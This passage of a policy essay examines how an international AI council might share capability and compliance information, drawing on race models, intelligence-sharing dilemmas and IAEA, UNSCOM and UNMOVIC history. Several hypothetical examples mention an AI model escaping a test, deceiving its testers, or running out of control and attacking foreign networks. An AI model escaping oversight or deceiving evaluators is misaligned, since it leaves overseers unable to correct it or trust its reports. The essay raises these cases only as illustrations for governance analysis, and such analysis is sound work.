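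- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own, under three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

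The table applies their formulas to two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1. The teams' capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5 in one case, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Disaster risk at 0.7 and 0.5 | Disaster risk at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/2*e* | 50% | 50% |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*e* + 1) | 65% | 55% |
| Both capabilities | lead in capability/*e* | 80% | 20% |

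In the close race, when both capabilities are known, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, although it would like to take more precautions. If it chose 0.3, its score would be 0.4, and the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. That would give the other team an almost 10% chance of success, which is better than the nothing it gets if the leader wins. So the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the other team could not overtake it even with no precautions. If the leader did not know how close its rival was, it would choose 0.35. In the lopsided race, the same knowledge makes the leader safer, because it can see that its rival is far behind and choose a safety level of 0.8.

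These two effects cancel out on average across all possible pairs of capabilities when *μ* and *e* are both 1, and the disaster risk is two-thirds whether or not the teams know each other's capability. If *μ* is 2, so that capability counts for more and cutting corners for less, knowing each other's capability raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. If *μ* is 1 but *e* is only 0.5, it lowers the average risk from 56% to 42%.

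Mutual knowledge leads to worse outcomes at high *μ* because it changes which teams take risks. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know their rival's capability, any two with similar capability will cut corners, even if both are strong.

Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Governments already know what their own laboratories can do, so a council would move them from knowing their own capability towards knowing everyone's. The model also leaves out agreements, since the teams can only respond to each other's choices. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy could make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree on something safer.

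### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If *d* is a state's lead in score, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. The older model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

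When *m* is low, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so neither leader nor laggard has much reason to do it. As *m* falls, states that know they are close together therefore quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because they must guess how much cutting safety would help them. In the main numerical example, with enmity set at 0.9, sharing information about capabilities lowers the risk of disaster when *m* is below about 6 and raises it above that. Sharing is therefore safer than secrecy during early, uncertain research, but not in the last stretch of a race between close and hostile rivals.

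The paper also considers the case where the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, which seems realistic for AI. This raises the risk under all three information conditions, partly because each state gets less of the benefit from its own precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical examples. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was far behind. Sputnik publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was a close competitor and started the space race. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

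These four cases were hand-picked, and each has other possible explanations. For instance, the treaty also brought help with civilian nuclear technology. The paper suggests that Moscow might have prevented the missile race by proving what it could do. That is less certain because McNamara kept asking for the missiles after learning how few the Soviets had.

For AI, the effect depends largely on how decisive governments think a lead is. Writing in 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. A government that expects it within a few years will probably treat each month's lead as more important. If the council revealed that China's supposed eight-month lag was really two months once unreleased systems were counted, the race model suggests that both sides would cut corners, but they might relax if the gap turned out to be fourteen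 months.

### Who is ahead, who is complying and what went wrong

Other research is divided on how states react to news about who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that losing ground leads to less safe development, although an idealised game is weak evidence about governments.

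A government in the lead may not slow down either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a government that must either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A front-runner confident of winning may choose to race, since it can't use its lead to take more precautions without giving up the prize, as the leader in Armstrong's model can.

Both attitudes appear in the history of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the American bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

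Information about compliance is more likely to slow a race, provided that the rivals want to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI firms whose shared risk of disaster is high compared with their profits. Each firm prefers to stop if and only if the others do. When the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will quit first. Governments in the same position could use a council to confirm that everyone has stopped. But they would start racing again if the council raised an alarm, so false alarms could be harmful.

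*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The two sides would need to know the size of the gap to set the terms, and would then need to check that each was keeping its promise.

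News of safety failures should, in principle, discourage all governments from racing. Suppose two governments both put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, and evidence from a serious incident persuades them that it is 40%. Racing becomes less attractive to both, whoever is ahead, and neither has learned that a small cut in safety would win the race.

Real incident reports would be harder to separate from news about capability. A report that a rival's AI agents escaped from a test shows that the rival's safeguards are poor, but it also reveals how capable the agents are. The government reading it might also decide that its own engineers would never be so careless. Even a danger that everyone accepts may only delay a project. In the 1940s Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the American government to wait for more calculations. The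 scientists concluded that ignition was improbable and carried out the test, although some were still worried.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals would use knowledge of rival projects to threaten them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence first (AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task), its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on training runs or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

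The threat of sabotage works only if governments can tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. If they miss a dangerous project, they won't sabotage it, and if they mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one, they may attack a country that was doing nothing unusual. A council that reduced both kinds of error would make deterrence more reliable. A government that had stopped its project could also use the council's inspectors to show that there was nothing to attack.

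*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views of the main danger. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. On that view, clearer information is stabilising even if it speeds up the race. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

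In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack a rival because it feared that the rival's AI was about to make its own nuclear weapons useless, even if no AI could do that. Fearon argues in his chapter that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming attack possible. If he is right, a trusted body could remove one motive for war by explaining why.

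Sometimes, though, the threat will be real, and learning about it could push a government to attack. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of winning a conflict with its rival today, but only a 10% chance after the rival's next breakthrough. The rival could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. If the weaker government doesn't know when the breakthrough will come, it may wait and hope. Once the council reports that the breakthrough is three months away, the government has a deadline for attacking, and the report might also help it choose targets.

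*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the more serious. If that is right, a council that only supplied information would not address the more serious cause of war.

American planning in 1961 shows how learning that a rival has fewer weapons than feared can make an attack look more practical. That September, Carl Kaysen, an adviser in Kennedy's White House, proposed contingency planning for a limited nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union's "handful" of ICBMs, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. His proposal came shortly before the estimate of 21 September, so the estimate did not prompt it, and a contingency plan is not a decision to attack. But the idea depended on the Soviet missiles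 being few enough to destroy, and it would have made little sense to anyone who still believed there were hundreds of them.

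## Would governments give the council their own intelligence?

Inspectors can check a data centre that a government has declared, but they need to be told about undeclared ones. In arms control, this information has usually come from national intelligence services. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes services and inspectors as complementary. Services are better at detecting the first signs of a hidden programme, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit the site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. This works only if the services share what they know. Arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, but it remains controversial.

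### The disclosure dilemma

If a government publishes intelligence that a rival is breaking an agreement, other states may help it put pressure on the rival. But the rival may also use the evidence to work out its source. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the gain from publishing an "incrimination benefit" and the harm an "adaptation cost". Governments face a dilemma only when both are present. They usually don't want to publish evidence against an ally, and they have little left to protect if the rival has already found the source.

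Disclosing intelligence can do severe harm. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders responded by having the graves destroyed and the remains scattered. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States released photographs of Soviet missiles, which won President Kennedy wide support. But Carnegie and Carson quote a memo from March 1963 in which the director of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had damaged America's ability to collect intelligence.

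A government could try publishing its conclusion without the details, which intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, because inspectors need the details to know where to look, and other governments need them to judge whether an accuser with an obvious interest is telling the truth. Sharing the details only with close allies doesn't help much either. They suggest that on the IAEA's Board, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

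Governments therefore often keep their intelligence to themselves. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but they did not share the information.

### A body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation that spreads everything it receives will receive little intelligence, although many scholars have assumed that such organisations help states cooperate by spreading information. A body that can keep secrets lets governments share evidence in confidence. Its own experts compare the evidence with other sources, and it publishes a conclusion without the sensitive parts. It needs secure procedures and a reputation for impartial technical judgement, because it asks governments to accept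 conclusions whose basis they cannot see.

The United States helped set up and fund the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but at first it refused to share intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the prosecutor's office adopted procedures for protecting confidential material, American officials supplied intelligence that helped it indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

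The protection need not be perfect. In an example with invented numbers, a government gains 10 if other states believe its accusation and loses 30 if the rival finds its source.

- If it publishes everything, it has a 90% chance of convincing them and is certain to lose the source, so it expects 9 − 30 = −21.
- If it publishes only its conclusion, it has a 10% chance of convincing them and keeps the source, for an expected gain of 1. Silence is worth 0, so even a 4% risk that the bare conclusion would betray the source makes silence the better choice.
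- If it goes to the council, whose finding has a 70% chance of convincing them, and the risk of a leak is 10%, it expects 7 − 3 = 4.

The council remains the best choice as long as the risk of a leak is below 20%. But if the source is worth 300, perhaps because it is a person in the rival's leading laboratory, the risk must be below 2%. A moderately secure council would therefore receive ordinary intelligence but not intelligence from the most valuable sources.

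Carnegie and Carson found that the bodies they studied rarely leaked. Part of their evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, some of whom had a stake in those bodies' reputation for keeping secrets. One interviewee admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but said its security was still useful against everyone else.

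### Iraq and North Korea

The IAEA began using members' intelligence after it failed to detect a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had agreed to declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors visited the sites it declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, inspectors checked one facility at a time and did not try to verify that a country had no undeclared material elsewhere. They discovered Iraq's secret programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

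Another Arms Control Association article, *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, says that Washington's unwillingness to share its intelligence was a critical reason the agency missed the programme. But Michael Wilson, who represented Australia on the agency's Board, points out in *Safeguards and the IAEA Board of Governors* that the great powers' own intelligence services had failed to detect Iraq's secret work. He also doubts that the Board would have backed an intrusive inspection in the 1980s, when several of those powers preferred Iraq to its enemy Iran. Both accounts may be partly right, since Washington could have had useful pieces of information without understanding what they showed together.

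The Board then agreed that the agency could use information from national sources. Some officials and academics feared that the agency would come to depend on the United States, and later revelations that the Americans had spied through UN inspections in Iraq did not ease that fear. The Board also declined to pay for extra staff to collect and assess intelligence, so the agency had few new people to check the information its members shared.

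North Korea soon gave it a reason to do so. In 1992 the agency analysed samples of the plutonium and nuclear waste that North Korea had declared, and the two did not match, which implied that the country had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. In a statement published by the IAEA (1993), the director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that two officials had then visited a suspicious building and seen a single storey containing military equipment. He said that another government's satellite pictures, taken during construction, showed a lower storey, since hidden by earth and landscaping. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with soil, trees and shrubs.

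North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place, saying both were military. It also objected that the agency had used American information. In February 1993 Blix's staff showed the Board the pictures in a closed session. According to Wilson, the pictures "tipped the scales decisively". Twenty-two of the 35 members sponsored a resolution demanding access, and it passed without a vote, with China's tacit support.

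This was about as favourable a case as the council could hope for. The agency had its own laboratory results before it relied on anyone's pictures, and Board members could examine the pictures themselves. The United States probably revealed little by sharing them, because North Korea was already trying to hide the sites from above and so must have known that satellites could photograph them. Even so, the inspectors never got into the two sites during the crisis. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1994 deal with the United States postponed inspection of the sites by up to five years.

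### Did better protection bring in more intelligence?

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested their theory on this period. They collected data on when governments gave the agency intelligence and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

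The direction of both changes fits the theory, but how much the agency's secrecy contributed is hard to know. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War created the political room for reform. It could also have encouraged governments to share more, whatever the agency's procedures. The shock of Iraq gave them another reason to share. Their new willingness may even have partly caused the reform, if states that already wanted to share intelligence pushed the agency to prepare for it.

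The fall in suspected facilities has more rival explanations. Wilson lists several changes from the same few years: South Africa revealed that it had dismantled six nuclear weapons, Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection, most of the former Soviet republics promised to remain without nuclear weapons, and exporters tightened their rules. But sharing more intelligence should, if anything, make a list of suspected sites longer, so increased sharing alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

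Counting secret disclosures is also difficult. The study's replication data come from files at the CIA, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research collections that include declassified American documents, so American disclosures are easier to find than Israeli or French ones. Recent disclosures may still be classified, which would hide some of the increase, but the IAEA also became more open about using outside information, which would exaggerate it.

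### Syria and Iran

By 2007 the agency had been taking members' intelligence for about 15 years, but members could still withhold it. On 6 September that year, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. More than seven months later, on 24 April 2008, the White House announced in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that the building had been a reactor capable of producing plutonium, built with North Korean help. The United States gave the agency its information the same day. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008), ElBaradei deplored the delay. *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (UN News, 2008) reports that he also regretted Israel's use of force before the agency could establish the facts.

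The evidence included dozens of photographs taken from ground level, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*. They suggest that somebody had been inside or had obtained an insider's files, so showing them while the building still stood would have put a source at risk. But the main reason for the silence was probably that Israel wanted the reactor destroyed, and a request for inspection would have warned Syria. American officials also said afterwards that they had feared early publicity would push Syria into retaliating. Storing the intelligence securely in Vienna would not solve either of these last two problems.

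Inspectors visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. If the two governments had told the agency earlier, inspectors might have examined the building while it was intact.

The agency received plenty of intelligence about Iran but could not show it to the Iranians. In 2005 American officials briefed it on documents that reportedly came from an Iranian laptop. These "alleged studies" described uranium processing, tests of high explosives and work on a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In 2008 Iran called the documents forgeries, saying that they lacked the security markings a secret programme would use and that anyone could have altered the electronic files.

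The agency could not settle this by giving Iran the originals. It had many of the documents only in electronic form, and the governments that supplied them had not authorised it to hand over copies. In some cases they had shown documents to its staff without leaving them. The agency's reports in 2008 and 2009 asked suppliers to relax these limits. Iran could refuse to answer detailed questions by saying that nobody would show it the evidence. This was a convenient excuse if the documents were genuine, but an innocent state would have made the same complaint.

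The agency's experts checked whether their sources agreed. By November 2011 they had more than a thousand pages of documents, information from over ten states, and the results of their own work, and they judged the material credible overall. Reports from ten services may not be independent, though, because services trade information and can repeat one another's mistakes. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009.

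Israel later seized half a ton of Iranian nuclear files from Tehran. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, argues that they reveal sites and equipment the agency did not know about and show that the programme continued in a more dispersed form after 2003. If the files are authentic, Iran's claim that the whole case was fabricated was false. But Israel decided which files outsiders saw, and when. Iranian officials were still accusing the agency of using forged Israeli documents shortly before Iran suspended cooperation with it in 2025.

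Like the accused state, third states such as Brazil or Indonesia could read the agency's reasoning in the 2011 report but could not see most of the documents. Such documents are sometimes forged. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the agency showed that letters about a uranium purchase from Niger were fakes, which it could do because it had the letters. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complains that specialists had changed how the agency works without explaining the changes even to its member states. Checking the evidence later is also difficult. In 1996 the Board decided to release its records after two years, but McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, found that essential documents, including minutes of its meetings, remained closed.

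### Originator control

The agency's trouble with the Iranian documents comes from originator control, the rule that the state that supplied intelligence decides who else may see it. Services insist on this rule because they cannot track a secret once they share it. If the United States could pass a British report to anyone it liked, Britain's source would depend on the discretion of people Britain had never vetted. Under originator control, the United States must ask Britain before sharing the report, even with an international body.

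A council that needed each intelligence service's consent to publish its reports would face many possible vetoes. Suppose a finding rests on reports from five services, each with an 80% chance of agreeing to publication. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The council could leave out the reports whose owners refused, but the published case might then look weaker than the one that convinced its experts.

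James Igoe Walsh examines the distrust behind such rules in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010). He treats sharing as a bargain in which either side can cheat without the other noticing. The supplier can slant or invent a report, and the recipient can guard it badly or pass it on. Close allies may trust each other enough to take the risk. Where states lack that trust, Walsh argues, a hierarchy can replace it. In this arrangement, a powerful state supplies money, training or protection in return for the right to direct and inspect part of its partner's intelligence work.

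The council could hardly use that solution, because neither Washington nor Beijing would let it supervise their intelligence agencies. In an earlier article, Walsh found that European Union institutions gave members the technical means to share intelligence but did not fully overcome their mistrust, even though those states had far more in common than the likely members of an AI council.

European institutions and the IAEA handle intelligence differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict Carnegie and Carson. European institutions mainly help members share intelligence with one another, while the IAEA can keep one member's report from all the others and tell them only what the agency concludes. A council that circulated raw intelligence would face the mistrust Walsh describes. If the council kept the intelligence to itself, it would probably receive more, but its members would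 have to accept more of its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### Choosing what the council sees

Governments would withhold some intelligence even from a perfectly secure council. Carnegie and Carson expect them to report on rivals and protect friends. A government that catches an ally breaking the rules can usually raise the matter privately, where it has more influence and embarrasses the ally less, and outsiders do not know what it has withheld. Governments may also keep quiet about a rival. In *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can undermine an agreement by revealing how common cheating is and how dangerous the cheats are to their neighbours. They argue that states enforcing the rules therefore publicise violations selectively.

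The best-informed members can use their intelligence to steer investigations. Suppose two blocs of states each hide five AI projects. The bloc with better spies tells the council about four of its rival's projects, while the rival finds and reports only one. The council confirms all five tips. Each finding is correct, but anyone who counts them will think the bloc with weaker spies cheats four times as much.

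Carnegie and Carson reply that an organisation can keep its reputation by analysing the intelligence it receives fairly, even if that intelligence is unbalanced. They add that outsiders seldom know enough about what the organisation receives to notice a bias. The bias would remain even if the organisation kept its reputation.

The IAEA's members once tried to avoid the problem with a rule about what information the agency could use. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from an American government laboratory, a safeguards specialist recalls that before 1993 the Board did not want the agency to use information that some states could not provide. The rule kept members equal, but if it had survived, the Board would never have seen the North Korean pictures.

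An AI council might be more balanced in one respect, because the United States and China both have strong intelligence services and a reason to report on each other. Middle powers without such services would have little to contribute and would depend on the two rivals for tips about undeclared projects. Neither rival would have much reason to report its own developers, or those of its friends.

### Which evidence about AI developers could governments share?

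The table lists what a government might know about a foreign developer and what it would risk by telling the council. The ratings are judgements based on the dilemma, since no AI council has tested them.

| Evidence | What it could help establish | What the developer's government might learn | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large data centre exists and is growing | Very little, if a commercial satellite could take the same picture | Low |
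| Chip sales and customs records | Who bought which chips | The seller's customers, and perhaps an informant in a smuggling case | Low to moderate |
| Intercepted messages | Plans, dates and orders | Which of its channels are insecure | High |
| Files copied from a company's network | Unreleased models, training methods, incident logs | How the intruder got in | High |
| A report from an employee | A concealed incident or a secret project | Who talked, if only a few people knew | Very high |

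Governments risk little by sharing satellite images, partly because a developer can't move a large data centre once it knows that others have seen it. Sharing a spy satellite's sharpest pictures would reveal more about what the satellite can do, but the council could often buy a commercial picture of the same place once it knew where to look. Chip records come from customs offices and companies more often than from spies, but they can contain trade secrets that a government would want the council to protect. Smugglers who learned how investigators had traced one shipment would also route the next one differently.

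Files copied from a company's network would be riskier to share. Carnegie notes in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* that revealing a cyber capability can quickly make it unusable, since the target can close the gap and others can copy the technique. A government that handed over the files would also be admitting that it had broken into a company in another country, quite possibly a fellow council member. Human sources may be in the most danger. If only a dozen people at a laboratory knew that a model had deceived its testers, a report of the incident would let the laboratory narrow its search for the source to those people.

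The easiest evidence to provide is also what capable governments need least. Blix explained to the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so inspectors looked for the waste. Similarly, a model's weights fit on a few drives, but the data centre that produced them can be seen from space. Inspectors can work out from nuclear waste how much plutonium somebody made, but they could learn almost nothing about a model from a picture of a data centre. Governments most want to know about unreleased models, better algorithms and hushed-up incidents, which outsiders would learn of mainly through human sources and computer intrusions.

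The council could use a sensitive report as a tip, send its own inspectors and publish only what they saw. Carnegie and Carson note that the inspectors' findings can make it unnecessary to share the original evidence. However, the accused state would have to admit the inspectors, and it could infer from a request to see one particular building that someone had disclosed information.

An AI council would also face better spies than the IAEA usually did. The United States or China would presumably be better able to break into the council than the Syrian, Iranian and North Korean governments were to break into the IAEA. In the earlier example, if the chance that the rival would read the file rose from 10% to 30%, the expected value of sharing would fall from 4 to 7 − 9 = −2, and the government would withhold its evidence.

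Governments would be more willing to share warnings of an immediate danger. American agencies already share terrorism warnings through tearlines, which National Intelligence University (2024) defines as portions of an intelligence report approved for disclosure. A tearline can leave out the source and still give others a warning they can act on. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese developer had lost control of an AI system that was attacking foreign networks, Washington would have a reason to tell other countries even if it could prove nothing in public. Leaving out details would matter less in a warning than in an accusation, because a government can patch its computers as a precaution before it decides whether the warning is true.

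## What does a government risk by letting the council inspect it?

A government that admits the council's inspectors puts its own industry and defences at risk, whereas the risk in giving the council intelligence is to its spies. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how the owner guards the building, and a rival that obtained the inspector's notes could use them.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

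Agreeing to limit arms would save both sides the cost of an arms race, and inspectors with enough access could catch almost any cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states have nevertheless made few such agreements because monitoring must meet two conflicting requirements. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

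Their model has two states, A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. This example uses invented numbers and doesn't discount future gains. The states are dividing something worth 100. Without a deal, A expects 60 and B expects 30, and arming or war destroys the other 10. B can spend 2 on a secret attempt to arm, which has a 20% chance of succeeding before A can respond. Success would raise B's share from 30 to 70.

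- **The least transparency that works.** B expects to gain 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6 by cheating. The most A can offer B for complying is the 10 that a deal saves. B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitors detect it, which they do with probability τ. To deter B, (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10 must be at least 6, so τ must be at least 0.5.
- **The most transparency that is safe.** B can also throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 36. That leaves at most 64 for A. If inspections that catch half of B's attempts also raise the value to A of attacking from 60 to 63, a deal is still possible. If they raise it to 70, the two sides' alternatives add up to 106, and no division of 100 can satisfy both.

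No level of transparency works when even the least intrusive inspection that would deter cheating reveals too much. (In the full model, this minimum level also rises as inspections make an attack more rewarding, which the example leaves out.) Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Inspectors can check that a state is not making nuclear material for bombs by visiting a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Checking that it is not building bombs from material it already has would require searching many military bases, because the work takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspection is also more dangerous for a secretive state than for one whose newspapers already report much of what inspectors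 would see.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in several negotiations. The naval agreements between the world wars needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed them, because a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspectors, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French learned of the shortage, they might stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

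In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. Later in the decade they proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought the arrangement was good enough, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

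These cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and have less evidence of Soviet thinking than of American. Domestic politics may matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty about a rival. The Soviet Union accepted missile inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so both explanations could apply to that decision.

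Neutral inspectors could in principle remove the conflict by telling A only whether B is complying. But A may worry that the inspectors won't report cheating, and B may worry that A has infiltrated them. Iraq worried about such infiltration in the 1990s, and had some reason to.

### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It borrowed much of what it needed. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane with American pilots. According to the United Nations (2000), UNSCOM relied mainly on staff seconded and paid by national governments. One of them recalled in a United Nations interview that the British Foreign Office had offered him the job and paid for his time there, although he was not in the Foreign Service.

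In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had supplied reconnaissance photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave the parts of the messages that concerned banned weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between weapons monitoring and spying, because the same organisations guarded the weapons and the regime. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post article that says the monitoring went on intermittently for nearly three years.

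Other claims rest on unnamed sources. One is that the material Washington kept helped it choose targets for the American and British air strikes of December 1998. Gellman (1999) reported in the Post that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM helped the Americans eavesdrop. Annan's spokesman said he had no evidence of any kind, and Butler told reporters that "we have never conducted spying for anybody", according to the Global Policy Forum.

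In March the Post described a separate operation. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that, according to the Post's sources, the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, and nobody had told UNSCOM. One American official told Gellman that Washington had not wanted to rely on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had told UNSCOM.

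Iraq went further, alleging that the inspectors themselves were spies. The public evidence does not support that description of UNSCOM, which a UN review credited with eliminating most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. But Iraqi leaders seem to have believed that inspections endangered them. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would threaten the regime's security. The United States was then trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the office that organised his protection.

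American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction to mean it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspection and avoided the 2003 war. This is hard to establish, since inspectors had returned to Iraq and were still working there days before the invasion.

Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM's inspectors had left just before the December strikes, but the spying reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to go back. Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for the commission's abolition. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that some officials feared the uproar would damage other UN disarmament work. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and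 Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

### UNMOVIC's rules

Under UNMOVIC's plan, most of its staff were UN employees who could not take instructions from any government, and governments promised not to try to influence them. Experts paid by a government could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. The Mail & Guardian reported that by the time inspections resumed, UNMOVIC had 270 people from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as UNSCOM had drawn on. Only 27 came from the United States, and a quarter of the team had worked for UNSCOM.

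UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, also wanted it to receive intelligence but give nothing in return. He described his rules in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today. A single specialist would receive all the intelligence that governments offered, and only Blix would also have an automatic right to see it. The supplier would decide whether inspectors could use it. Blix would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. He admitted that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence services what it was interested in, so a little information would still reach them.

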